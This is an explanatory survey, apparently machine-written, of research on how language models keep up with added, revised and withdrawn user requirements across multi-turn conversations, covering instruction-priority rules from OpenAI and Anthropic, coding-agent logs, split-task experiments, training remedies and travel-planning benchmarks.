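# How well language models take up new information and changed preferences during a conversation

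## What changes during a conversation, and what a model should do about it

Most people use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by holding a conversation, and the opening message seldom contains everything they want. Someone asks for a summary, adds a word limit, changes the limit, drops a rule about layout, points out an error and then asks for an email that uses the same facts. Keeping up with such changes is a different ability from carrying out a task stated in full at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took tasks that current models did well when a single message contained the whole request, turned them into conversations in which the request changed, and found lower scores in almost every comparison.

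### How a conversation reaches the model

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so only its input changes during a conversation. For each reply, the application sends the model the conversation so far, and the model produces the next message from it. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, a conversation is a list of messages. Each message has a role that marks its source: OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or a tool such as a web browser.

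The input therefore contains both old and new requirements. If a user asks for bullet points in the first message and cancels them in the fourth, the model receives the request, the three bulleted answers in between, and the cancellation. Nothing deletes the original request or marks it as expired, and the bulleted answers may well be longer than the sentence that cancels it. To adapt to the user, the model has to work out for every reply which statements in the history still hold.

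Sometimes the model receives only part of the conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI truncates it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant information. The user may not know which parts the model still receives, and a requirement from the first message can be lost even though nobody withdrew it. Developers can also send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Researchers can use this to place a model in the middle of a conversation they wrote themselves.

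### The kinds of change

A turn here is one message from the user and the model's reply. A constraint is a requirement that an answer must satisfy, such as a word limit. An active requirement is one that holds now, after all additions, changes and withdrawals. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) describes a user who wants a summary in bullet points, sets a word limit, drops the bullets, asks about something unrelated and then returns to the summary. The table extends this example to the other changes researchers have studied.

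| Turn | What the user does | Kind of change | Active requirements afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a summary of a report on a town's bus service, in bullet points | Opening request | Summary; bullet points |
| 2 | Sets a limit of 100 words | Added detail | Summary; bullet points; at most 100 words |
| 3 | Raises the limit to 150 words | Revision | Summary; bullet points; at most 150 words |
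| 4 | Drops the bullet points | Withdrawal | Summary; at most 150 words |
| 5 | Turns down the model's offer to add a table of fares | Rejected proposal | Summary; at most 150 words |
| 6 | Points out that the new timetable starts in March, not in May as the model wrote | Correction | Summary; at most 150 words |
| 7 | Asks for an email telling residents about the new timetable | Task switch | Email to residents; March as the starting date; the word limit is in doubt |
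| 8 | Returns to the summary and asks for a final version | Return to the earlier task | Summary; at most 150 words |

When a user adds a detail, everything they said earlier still applies. Gradual disclosure is when the task stays the same and the user gives its details over several turns. The user in the example may have had the 100-word limit in mind from the start, or may have thought of it after seeing a long first draft. The model cannot distinguish these cases and does not need to, because the same requirements apply in both.

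A revision replaces one value with another, so the model has to recognise that both statements concern the same thing. A new 150-word limit replaces the earlier 100-word limit, whereas a ten-word limit for the title would be added to it. A withdrawal cancels a requirement without replacing it, which leaves some room for interpretation. Strictly, a user who drops the bullet rule now permits any layout, but in ordinary speech that user wants prose. A model relapses when it acts on a requirement that the user has withdrawn or replaced. In one of Varshney and Yadav's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, relapsed on about 11% of the turns after a change.

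The rejected proposal leaves the requirements unchanged, although the history now contains a description of a fares table. If the user had accepted it, the table would have become a requirement in the model's words. The correction doesn't change the requirements either, but the model does have to change its answer. The summary with the wrong month was wrong from the start, unlike the 100-word summary, which was right until the user raised the limit. Users' corrections can also be wrong, but here the model can check the month against the report.

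The task switch is the hardest entry in the table to fill in. The starting date clearly carries over into the email and the request for a summary does not, but the word limit could go either way. Tack and colleagues' formal model of changing requests covers details revealed, details revised and tasks switched. They give the example of a user who looks for a restaurant and then wants to book it, so some details of the search carry over into the booking. When the user in the table returns to the summary, the 150-word limit applies again and the bullet points remain cancelled, even though an email with its own layout has come between those instructions and the new request.

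### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a procedure for deciding which instruction should prevail when two conflict. The model first gathers every candidate instruction from the Model Spec and from the plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with one of higher authority, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that looks like a mistake. A later message supersedes an earlier one if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context of the request. Under this procedure, the revised word limit replaces the original and the cancelled request for bullets no longer applies, because the old and new instructions both came from the user.

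When two messages conflict, the later one takes precedence if they have equal rank; otherwise the higher-ranked one does. OpenAI's order of authority runs from its root rules, which no message can override, down through system-level rules, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions to default guidelines. If the bus company runs the chat application and has told the model to keep every answer under 100 words, the user's later request for 150 words does not lift that limit. The model's own messages, the output of tools and quoted text are at the bottom of the order and have no authority. The model's offer of a fares table is therefore not binding until the user accepts it, and the model should not follow a sentence in the bus report that calls for a summary in French unless someone with authority tells it to.

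When it is unclear whether a user is following up or changing the subject, as with the email, OpenAI also wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as relevant if that is plausible, and to consider cues such as the time between messages. Under this rule, the 150-word limit probably applies to an email that the user requests a minute later. But users who really have moved on then get answers that still follow the requirements of the old task.

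The wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI later updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on teenage users, false premises and candour about a model's limits, along with minor edits, but none to the treatment of later instructions. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that its production models do not yet fully match it.

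Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer judgement to strict rules in *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for Anthropic's models. They ask Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its "principals" want, meaning the operators who build applications on Anthropic's platform and the people who use those applications. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. In one of their examples, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content changed. By the same reasoning, a user who raises a word limit wants a longer summary and has not asked for a new angle on the report. Claude should also follow standards that the user never mentions, such as staying in the programming language already in use. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without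 asking for a justification, which would cover the bus company's limit of 100 words.

Interpretation matters most when following the latest message would give the wrong result. A user might set up a guessing game and tell the model to keep the secret word hidden until the tenth guess, however much the user begs. Three guesses later the user writes, "Oh, just tell me." Although that message would override the earlier one if read alone, it is more plausibly part of the game, because the user made a rule about how to treat exactly such messages.

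### How often real users change or correct a request

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, language models that can read and edit files and run commands. The developers had installed a logging tool, Entire.io, and agreed to make their logs public. By September 2026 the collection held more than 229,000 user prompts. A language model used the preceding conversation to classify each prompt that was not an interruption as a correction, a rejection, a report of failure or none of these.

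In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in one of those three ways after roughly 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions while the agent was working are included. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Little of this correction seems to come from people changing their minds. Baumann and colleagues also labelled each session by the user's overall behaviour, and the most common label was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the details. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, made up 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the code and 8.0% of the rest. Those figures probably understate how often requirements change, because each session received only one label, and a user who revised one requirement among twenty corrections would still count as a nitpicker. The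 model that rated the sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100 for success, so frequent correction doesn't mean that the work fails.

Baumann and colleagues caution that their users are early adopters and that language models make mistakes as annotators, although the team did check the labels against those of human experts. *RealSWE* (2026), which used an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions, found that more than half of the opening requests reviewed were agent text or tool wrapping recorded as the user's words. Only 718 prompts by actual users remained. That check covered only opening requests, and pushback comes later in a session, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the error in the 46% figure.

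*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses a larger collection, which combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports the chat histories of coding agents. Both sets come from developers who left their logs in public repositories. People who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a letter may revise their requests more often or less often than programmers do.

### How experiments measure adaptation

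Researchers can tell from logs how often requests change, but not whether a change caused a failure, since nobody knows how the agent would have done without it. Experimenters therefore add a single-turn control, which states the final form of the task in one message. If a model passes the control but fails the conversation, it has trouble with the conversation, whereas failing both means the task itself is too hard for it. Tack and colleagues start with an existing test question that has a known answer and write plausible earlier turns that lead up to it. For example, a user who ends up wanting a restaurant in Brooklyn first asks about New York. The original question serves as the control, and both versions are scored with the same answer key.

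In such experiments, a script or a second language model simulates the user. Tack and colleagues use a script in which each message contains only what is new, with a lead-in such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". An optional second model can reword the messages to suit the previous reply without changing their content. Scripts make the changes easy to control and repeat, but a scripted user goes on to the next change even when the last answer was wrong. The developers in SWE-chat, by contrast, objected after nearly half of their prompts.

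A program can score exact requirements, such as a word count or a forbidden word. Varshney and Yadav attach a small program to each constraint to check whether an answer satisfies it. From the results they compute persistence, the share of active requirements that an answer satisfies, and relapse, which measures whether answers still follow requirements that no longer apply. A model can score well on persistence and still relapse. For example, once the user has dropped the bullets, a bulleted summary of 120 words meets the one formal constraint still in force, but it counts as a relapse. An answer can also obey an old rule by chance. A prose summary of 90 words obeys the old 100-word limit, but this doesn't show that the model is still following it. Varshney and Yadav therefore count relapse only for a rule that the model's answers satisfy at most 10% of the time when nobody has asked for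 it.

No program can check whether an email sounds friendly, so for such requirements researchers use a judge model, a second language model that grades the answer, as Baumann and colleagues did for their sessions. A judge can take meaning into account, but it also makes errors, and Tack and colleagues regard the reliability of such grading as an open question. Scoring by program avoids those errors, but it is a narrower test because it uses word counts and layouts in place of the less exact requests people make in conversation.

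## The same task given in one message or one detail at a time

Giving a model the details of a task one at a time is the simplest case to test, because the requirements never conflict. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks in one message and in pieces, and found that scores were 39% lower on average when the tasks came in pieces. In the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) call the experiment a controlled stress test and caution against reading it as a direct measurement of natural conversation.

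### How the experiment works

The team started from existing test questions that state everything at once. A language model split each question into pieces and reworded them as things a person might say in a chat. The first piece always gives the overall aim, and the others have to make sense in any order. The team discarded questions that yielded fewer than three pieces. They ran each remaining question ten times in its original wording, ten times with all the pieces in one message, and ten times with those pieces shuffled. They dropped any question that scored below 80% of its original-wording score in either of the last two forms. Two authors then reviewed every question that remained.

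Here is a slightly reworded problem from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems: "Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take until he has 60?" Eight melt in an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is five hours. The split version divides the problem into five pieces.

| Piece | What the user reveals | What a solver can work out so far |
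|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question: how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | Nothing |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Nothing |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | A rate, but no target |
| 4 | He wants 60 | Three hours, if none melt |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | Five hours |

A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours, then have to abandon that answer when the fifth arrives.

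GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It is given all the pieces and the conversation so far, and each turn it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that fits best, such as one that answers a question the tested model has just asked. The tested model isn't told that more details are coming. Whenever a reply contains a full answer, the software extracts and scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The tested model therefore gets several attempts at a split task, with only the best counting, but just one attempt when it receives the whole task at once. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

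The models wrote Python functions, wrote database queries, called software tools, solved maths problems, captioned tables and summarised about twenty documents with citations. Each of the six tasks had between 90 and 120 split instructions. Every model ran ten times on each instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

### Scores in 2025 and since

The 15 models were the strong and the small models of 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. All of them did worse on split tasks overall. Of the 88 pairings of model and task, only Cohere's Command A on captions showed no drop, scoring 27.7 in the whole condition and 27.9 in the split one. Stronger models did not keep a larger share of their scores. GPT-4.1 retained 62% of its whole-task performance, while Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, retained 63%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem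 at length before they answer, did no better, with OpenAI's o3 retaining 64% and DeepSeek-R1 61%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the comparison on newer models with four of the six tasks. They also put the pieces in a logical order, in case a jumbled order had caused the failures. Scores still dropped when tasks were split. GPT-5.2's scores on the four tasks averaged 91.1 when the tasks were given whole and 48.5 when they were split.

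| Model (source) | Code | Database queries | Tool calls | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Laban and colleagues) | 96.6 → 72.6 | 93.0 → 46.0 | 94.7 → 62.9 | 91.7 → 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Laban and colleagues) | 97.4 → 68.1 | 97.3 → 43.8 | 97.8 → 36.3 | 90.2 → 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (Liu and colleagues) | 83.2 → 39.4 | 96.3 → 49.4 | 90.2 → 35.6 | 94.5 → 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (Liu and colleagues) | 98.3 → 78.4 | 94.4 → 43.6 | 92.2 → 42.3 | 94.0 → 78.8 |

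*Scores out of 100, for the whole task and then for the split task.*

Splitting a question rewords it, which might lose a detail or make the question harder. Laban and colleagues therefore tested a joined condition, in which one message lists all the pieces as bullet points. Models kept 95.1% of their original score on joined tasks, so lost information can't explain a drop of 39%. The 95.1% is slightly inflated because the team had already removed the questions that suffered most from joining. Small models lost more than large ones, and OLMo-2-13B, for example, kept 86.5% of its score.

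Rewording matters more when a system searches a collection of documents before it answers, because new wording also changes the search query. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests such systems under the same three conditions. Delivering the pieces over several turns recovered part of the loss from rewording because the system searched again after each message, but every search method still scored lower than it did with the whole question. Without search, split questions scored only 1.5 points out of 100 below joined ones, a far smaller loss than in Laban and colleagues' tasks.

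Translation seems unaffected. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the simulated user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it in one message. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones. Laban and colleagues suspect that the drop is largest on tasks where each detail can affect the entire solution, as the detail about melting snowballs does.

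Splitting a task across just two messages can make a model's results much less consistent. Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 instructions into anywhere from one to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are two, though for GPT-4o the gap kept growing.

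### Aptitude and unreliability

An average score can fall because a model can no longer solve some tasks at all, or because it now solves them on some attempts and fails on others. Laban and colleagues use the ten runs of each instruction to tell these apart. If the runs produce scores S₁ to S₁₀, then:

- average performance is the mean of the ten scores;
- aptitude is their 90th percentile, roughly the score in a good run;
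- unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the distance between a good run and a bad one.

They calculate each figure for each instruction, then average over all instructions. The next table adapts their illustration, with ten pass-or-fail tasks run ten times each.

| Condition | What the model does | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Solves nine tasks every time and the tenth never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
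| Split, with ability lost | Solves six tasks every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split, with reliability lost | Solves nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and the tenth never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results look more like the last row. When tasks were split across messages instead of given whole, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same split instruction were about 50 points apart.

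The measure makes this result more likely on pass-or-fail tasks, which were four of the six. A model gets 100 for both aptitude and unreliability whether it solves a task in seven runs out of ten or in three. A fall from ten successes to three would therefore count entirely as lost reliability. Still, the high aptitude scores mean that the models could solve most of the split tasks at least some of the time. This is why Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one, preferably with all the requirements in the first message.

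Part of the variation comes from chance in how a model picks each word. A setting called temperature controls this, and at zero the model almost always picks the most likely word. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on whole tasks from 17.8 to 2.8. On split tasks, unreliability was still 29.7 with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Even at zero, a model can reply differently to the same input, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

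### What goes wrong during the conversation

Laban and colleagues found in their logs that premature answers were strongly associated with failure. In code and maths, conversations averaged 30.9 if the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 if it waited until the last fifth. They attribute this to the assumptions a model makes to fill the gaps in an early answer, which then conflict with what the user says later. The difference may be partly an artefact, because a conversation stops as soon as an answer is right, so a correct first answer always falls in the last turn. If the team measured position relative to the turns that actually took place, the earlier groups contain only conversations whose first answer was wrong.

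Later answers also grew longer, as if the model kept adding to its old attempt instead of starting over. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the task was split across messages than when it came in one. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn, and models neglected those from the middle turns. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to the newest documents and 8% to those from the second turn. On five of the six tasks, conversations with long replies scored worse than those with short ones.

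These are all correlations, but Laban and colleagues came closer to finding a cause when they added a recap to the conversation. After the last piece, the simulated user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated every piece and asked for another attempt. GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the joined message, which contains the same pieces with no conversation before them. Forgetting can't account for the remaining 14 points, because the recap had just repeated every requirement, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the score.

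A recap at the end is also hard to use, since nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Restating all the earlier pieces in every message avoids this problem, but it raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3. Warning the model beforehand that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask questions, raised the score to 60.2.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies lower its accuracy. They took finished conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and had it write the last answer again, once with the full conversation and once with its earlier replies deleted. Deleting the replies raised accuracy from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls and from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths, and by about five points each on database queries and code. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a similar partial recovery on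 GSM8K problems split across messages. In some of the conversations where removing the replies fixed the answer, the model had originally invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer.

### The intent-mismatch explanation

Liu and colleagues agree that models guess early, but they consider a provisional answer a sensible response to an incomplete request, since developers train models to be helpful. They think the problem starts with the next message, in which the simulated user usually supplies another detail without objecting to a wrong guess. The model can take this as approval of its assumptions, even though the user didn't intend it that way.

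They express this as a formula in which the chance of a good response is a sum over all the things the user might mean. Each term multiplies the chance that the model infers that meaning by the chance that it then carries out the task well. They argue that conversation lowers only the first factor, because users leave out information the model needs to infer their meaning. A larger model would just be better at guessing what the average user wants. They conclude that neither scale nor better training can close the gap on its own.

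Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the model doing the task. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derives by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score on tasks split across messages rose from 48.5 to 72.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's rose from 60.8 to 81.9. Remembering the facts doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since a tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, compared with 73.9 with the mediator.

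The experiment doesn't support the claim about missing information well. By the last turn the user has supplied every piece, and models do nearly as well with those pieces in one message as with the original question. The mediator's success doesn't establish the claim either, because the mediator both clarifies the request and removes the old replies from what the working model receives. Liu and colleagues' published rules include an instruction for the mediator to use only what the user provided and ignore the AI's responses. Its gains could therefore come from removing the old replies, as in Zheng and colleagues' deletion test.

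That test doesn't decide between the two accounts, though, because deleting a model's earlier guesses stops it both from relying on them and from mistaking the user's silence for approval. In the recap, GPT-4o was told outright that its previous answers were wrong, and it still scored well below its result on the joined message, so misread silence can't be the whole explanation. Reliance on earlier replies doesn't explain everything either. With its old replies removed, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.5% on tool calls, compared with about 82% when given the whole task at once, so scattered, reworded requests seem to be harder for it even when it has no earlier replies to rely on.

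### Training models to wait and to recover

Three teams have used training to narrow the gap considerably, at least in small models. Their results are evidence against Liu and colleagues' argument that training cannot help.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Because rewarding only correct answers would encourage guessing, they withhold some pieces of the question in a tenth of the training conversations and reward the model for declining to answer. Training starts with whole questions and splits them into more pieces as the model improves. Averaged over four tasks, Qwen3-8B's score on split questions rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its score when the pieces were joined in one message. When a question lacked necessary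 details, the model said so 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%.

The results depended heavily on the proportion of unanswerable conversations in training. Before training, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B kept 58.8% of the score it got when the details were joined in one message. Training with no unanswerable conversations raised this to 64.3%, and training with a tenth unanswerable raised it to 71.9%. When half were unanswerable, it fell to 27.4% because the model had learned to decline almost everything.

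*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trains models in two stages. The model first learns from example conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for a specific missing detail, until it has everything. This stage alone makes models too hesitant. In the second stage, an untrained copy of the model receives the joined message while the model in training goes through the split conversation, and training brings the latter's final answer closer to the copy's, word by word. On maths, the split scores of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights reached 92–100% of their original joined scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage raised the split score from 44.7 to 55.6, and both stages together raised it to 71.7, level with its joined score of 71.5. But the smallest model's score on joined messages fell from 60.2 to 52.6.

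MAIGO, Zheng and colleagues' method, also has the model learn from itself, but it trains the model's replies in the middle of the conversation as well as at the end. For each intermediate reply, the reference is what the model would likely write if its own earlier replies were absent. Qwen2.5-7B's score on split tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.1, while its average on whole tasks fell from 79.3 to 78.6. Without the training on intermediate replies, the split score was 4.5 points lower.

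All three teams trained Qwen2.5-7B, which allows a rough comparison.

| Method | Maths, split | Maths, one message | Tool calls, split | Tool calls, one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rewards (Li and colleagues) | 59.8 → 79.2 | 82.2 | 35.0 → 49.3 | 95.8 |
| Found in Conversation (Chen and colleagues) | 58.9 → 78.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 → 85.0 | 95.2 |
| MAIGO (Zheng and colleagues) | 70.5 → 82.5 | 89.1 | 17.8 → 46.8 | 82.2 |

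*Split scores before and after training. One-message scores are from before training, on joined messages for the first two methods and whole tasks for MAIGO.*

The maths results are similar, but the scores in the tool-call column can't be used to rank the methods. The same untrained model scored from 17.8 to 42.4 on tool calls because the teams used different test questions and simulated users. The teams also trained it on different amounts of tool-call data. Li and colleagues trained only on maths and code, Chen and colleagues added a few dozen tool-call examples, and Zheng and colleagues used 6,400.

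None of the teams trained a model with more than 14 billion weights, so it is unknown how much these methods would help a model like GPT-5.2. Their simulated users are also cooperative, and in the main experiments they never take back anything they said. Chen and colleagues ran one preliminary test in which the user gave false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate in that test as it was when the user gave the correct values from the start.

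## Adding constraints to a travel plan, and the order in which they arrive

The requirements in a travel plan draw on the same money and the same days. If a user asks for better restaurants without changing the budget, the new restaurants may push the trip over it, and the model then has to save money somewhere else. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested whether models can make this adjustment and whether it matters if the budget comes first or last.

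### The same constraints in one, two or three turns

Oh and colleagues took 120 requests for groups of two to eight people from TravelPlanner, a 2024 collection of trip-planning tasks. Each request has a budget, which they call a global constraint because every booking counts towards it. Each also has one to three local constraints, each of which applies to a single kind of booking. The local constraints cover room type, house rules (such as whether pets are welcome) and cuisine.

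In the one-turn version, the user states every constraint in the first message. In the two-turn version, the user holds back one constraint until the second message, and in the three-turn version, the user adds two constraints, one after the other. The model also receives a list of the available flights, hotels and restaurants with their prices, so it only has to plan, not search.

The score is the constraint pass rate:

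constraint pass rate = constraints satisfied, added up over all plans ÷ constraints that apply, added up over all plans

This is persistence pooled over many plans. Suppose two friends want a three-day trip to Lisbon for at most €900, with a private room. After getting a first plan, they ask for one Italian dinner.

| | First plan | Plan with the Italian dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Flights for two | €360 | €360 |
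| Private room, two nights | €260 | €260 |
| Five meals each | €220 | €296 |
| Total | €840 | €916 |
| Constraints satisfied | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The second plan has a pass rate of 0.67. It satisfies both local constraints but fails the global one, although a room costing €10 less a night would have brought the total down to €896. If a second group's plan satisfies four of its five constraints, the two trips together satisfy six of eight, a rate of 0.75. Trips with more constraints count for more because the rate pools constraints across trips.

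### Results by order

Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024.

| When the constraints arrive | GPT-4o, budget | GPT-4o, local | Llama, budget | Llama, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first message | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Two turns, budget last | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Two turns, a local constraint last | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Three turns, local then budget | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
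| Three turns, budget then local | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o and Llama both kept to the budget more often when it came last. The difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Llama over two turns, and 8 and 4 points over three. Order hardly affected how often they met local constraints. When a local constraint came after the budget, plans that had been within budget often went over it, and this consistently happened more often than over-budget plans coming back within it. The models seldom used the extra turn to fix an earlier mistake.

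Oh and colleagues suggest that introducing constraints one by one could be an effective strategy for complex planning, but their results don't show that it is generally better or worse than giving all the constraints in a single message. Compared with the single message, GPT-4o did better on the budget when the budget came last and worse when a local constraint came last. Llama's budget score rose by 23 points when the budget came last and by one point when a local constraint did. On local constraints, GPT-4o scored four points lower with two turns than with the single message, while Llama scored five or six points higher.

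The conditions also differ in more than the number of turns. A model that receives the budget last already has a complete plan and only one thing to fix, whereas a model given everything in a single message gets one attempt at the whole plan. A fairer comparison would give the single-message model another turn too, with a request to check its plan. Some of the differences are also small. With 120 requests, the gap between 0.52 and 0.47 is about six plans.

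The first message probably helps explain why Flex-TravelPlanner doesn't show the large losses that Laban and colleagues found on their split tasks. Their first message gave only the general aim, while Flex-TravelPlanner's leaves out at most two constraints, so most of the first plan can stay.

### When an optional preference meets a fixed budget

In a separate test with 134 requests, the second message added a preference that did not fit the user's budget. It asked for a certain cuisine, or restaurants above a certain rating, a given number of times "if possible". Oh and colleagues set the budget below the lowest cost of meeting both this preference and the other local constraints. A model that understood the priorities would keep to the budget and meet the preference only in part or not at all.

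GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models prioritized a new, optional preference over an older, firm limit. That is plausible, but both models also often exceeded the budget in the main two-turn test. When a compulsory local constraint came last, GPT-4o did so in 53% of plans and Llama in 55%, even though an affordable plan existed. Measuring how much of the overspending the preference caused would require running the same 134 requests without it.

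All of these results come from models that are now outdated. Oh and colleagues tested only added constraints, to make sure that the main tasks stayed solvable, so the figures do not cover cases where a user raises the budget or drops the cuisine requirement. They also gave the models no prompting aids, such as worked examples or an instruction to recheck the total.

### What a separate list and a checker add

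Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a project at Google Cloud, built a planner that does such rechecking. It divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own job:

1. A search agent collects flights, hotels and restaurants.
2. A constraint manager lists everything the plan must satisfy, including rules that nobody states, such as returning to the city of departure.
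3. A planner drafts an itinerary.
4. A checker compares the draft with the list and sends it back if it fails, up to three times.
5. If the checker finds that no plan can work with the options at hand, a search advisor works out what is missing and the search starts again.

When the user adds a constraint, ATLAS's constraint manager rewrites the list of constraints, and its planner tries again with the options it already has. ATLAS searches for more options only if that fails.

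Choi and colleagues compared ATLAS with ReAct, a common method in which one model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They used two- and three-turn tasks built the same way as Oh and colleagues', and treated both the budget and the number of travellers as global constraints.

| Constraints added after the first message | ReAct | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| One local | 30.2% | 39.2% |
| One global | 26.3% | 39.6% |
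| Local, then global | 15.3% | 33.6% |
| Global, then local | 17.2% | 31.8% |

*Share of plans that satisfy every constraint, including common-sense rules.*

These percentages are lower than the pass rates above because a single error fails the whole plan here, and because the agents have to find the flights and hotels themselves. ATLAS gained 9 to 13 points with one added constraint and 15 to 18 with two. The order of the constraints changed each method's score by about two points, and ReAct did slightly better with the global constraint first. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a score for the whole plan can stay about the same when other failures replace budget failures.

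The gains come from more than keeping a better list. The ReAct baseline had no checker and could not search again after a failed plan. In tests where one message stated the whole request, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, ATLAS succeeded on 44.4% of requests. It succeeded on 30.0% without the constraint manager, and a version with three checks but no renewed searches reached 31.1%. Oh and colleagues' models were given all the options at the start, so renewed searching would not have helped them.

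### One message or several in newer models

*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer travel conversations, with up to 15 user messages and sometimes more than 150 tool calls. GPT-5.2 did best of the models tested. Across all difficulty levels, 18.5% of its results had no violations, and 45% passed a looser standard that allows one missed user requirement and two lapses in sound planning.

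DeepSeek-V3.2 was also tested with requests given either in a single message or over several turns. It scored about ten points higher with a single message on constraints that involve the whole itinerary, such as visiting sights during their opening hours and in a sensible order. On local constraints, such as a hotel's cancellation policy or a type of cuisine, it did as well or better over several turns, because it could correct one point at a time. On the two hardest sets of conversations, the multi-turn score under the looser standard was more than 20 points lower.

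This fits Oh and colleagues' finding that global constraints are the fragile ones. But it doesn't isolate the effect of gradual disclosure, because the harder conversations also contain reversals, vague wishes and switches between two versions of a trip.

### Constraints that come to light only when a plan breaks them

People don't always know their constraints in advance, and someone may remember that the iron is broken only when a plan calls for it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. The model starts with only the task. In the main setting, a hidden list contains an average of about 20 facts about the home (such as "there is no iron") and 22 user preferences (such as a worry about tools that produce high heat).

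When a plan breaks hidden constraints, a simulated user reveals those constraints and the model plans again. If the model proposes an iron, the user says that the home has none and that they dislike high heat. Proposing a hot hair dryer next would break a constraint the user has already revealed. The conversation ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when the turns run out, or when the model fails twice in a row without breaking a new constraint, which usually means it is repeating an old mistake.

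The valid plan rate is the share of tasks that end with a plan that breaks no constraint. To count towards accuracy, the plan must also score at least four out of five for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety, as judged by three other models.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid plan rate | Repeated violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 89.6% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.5% | 77.0% | 1.36 |
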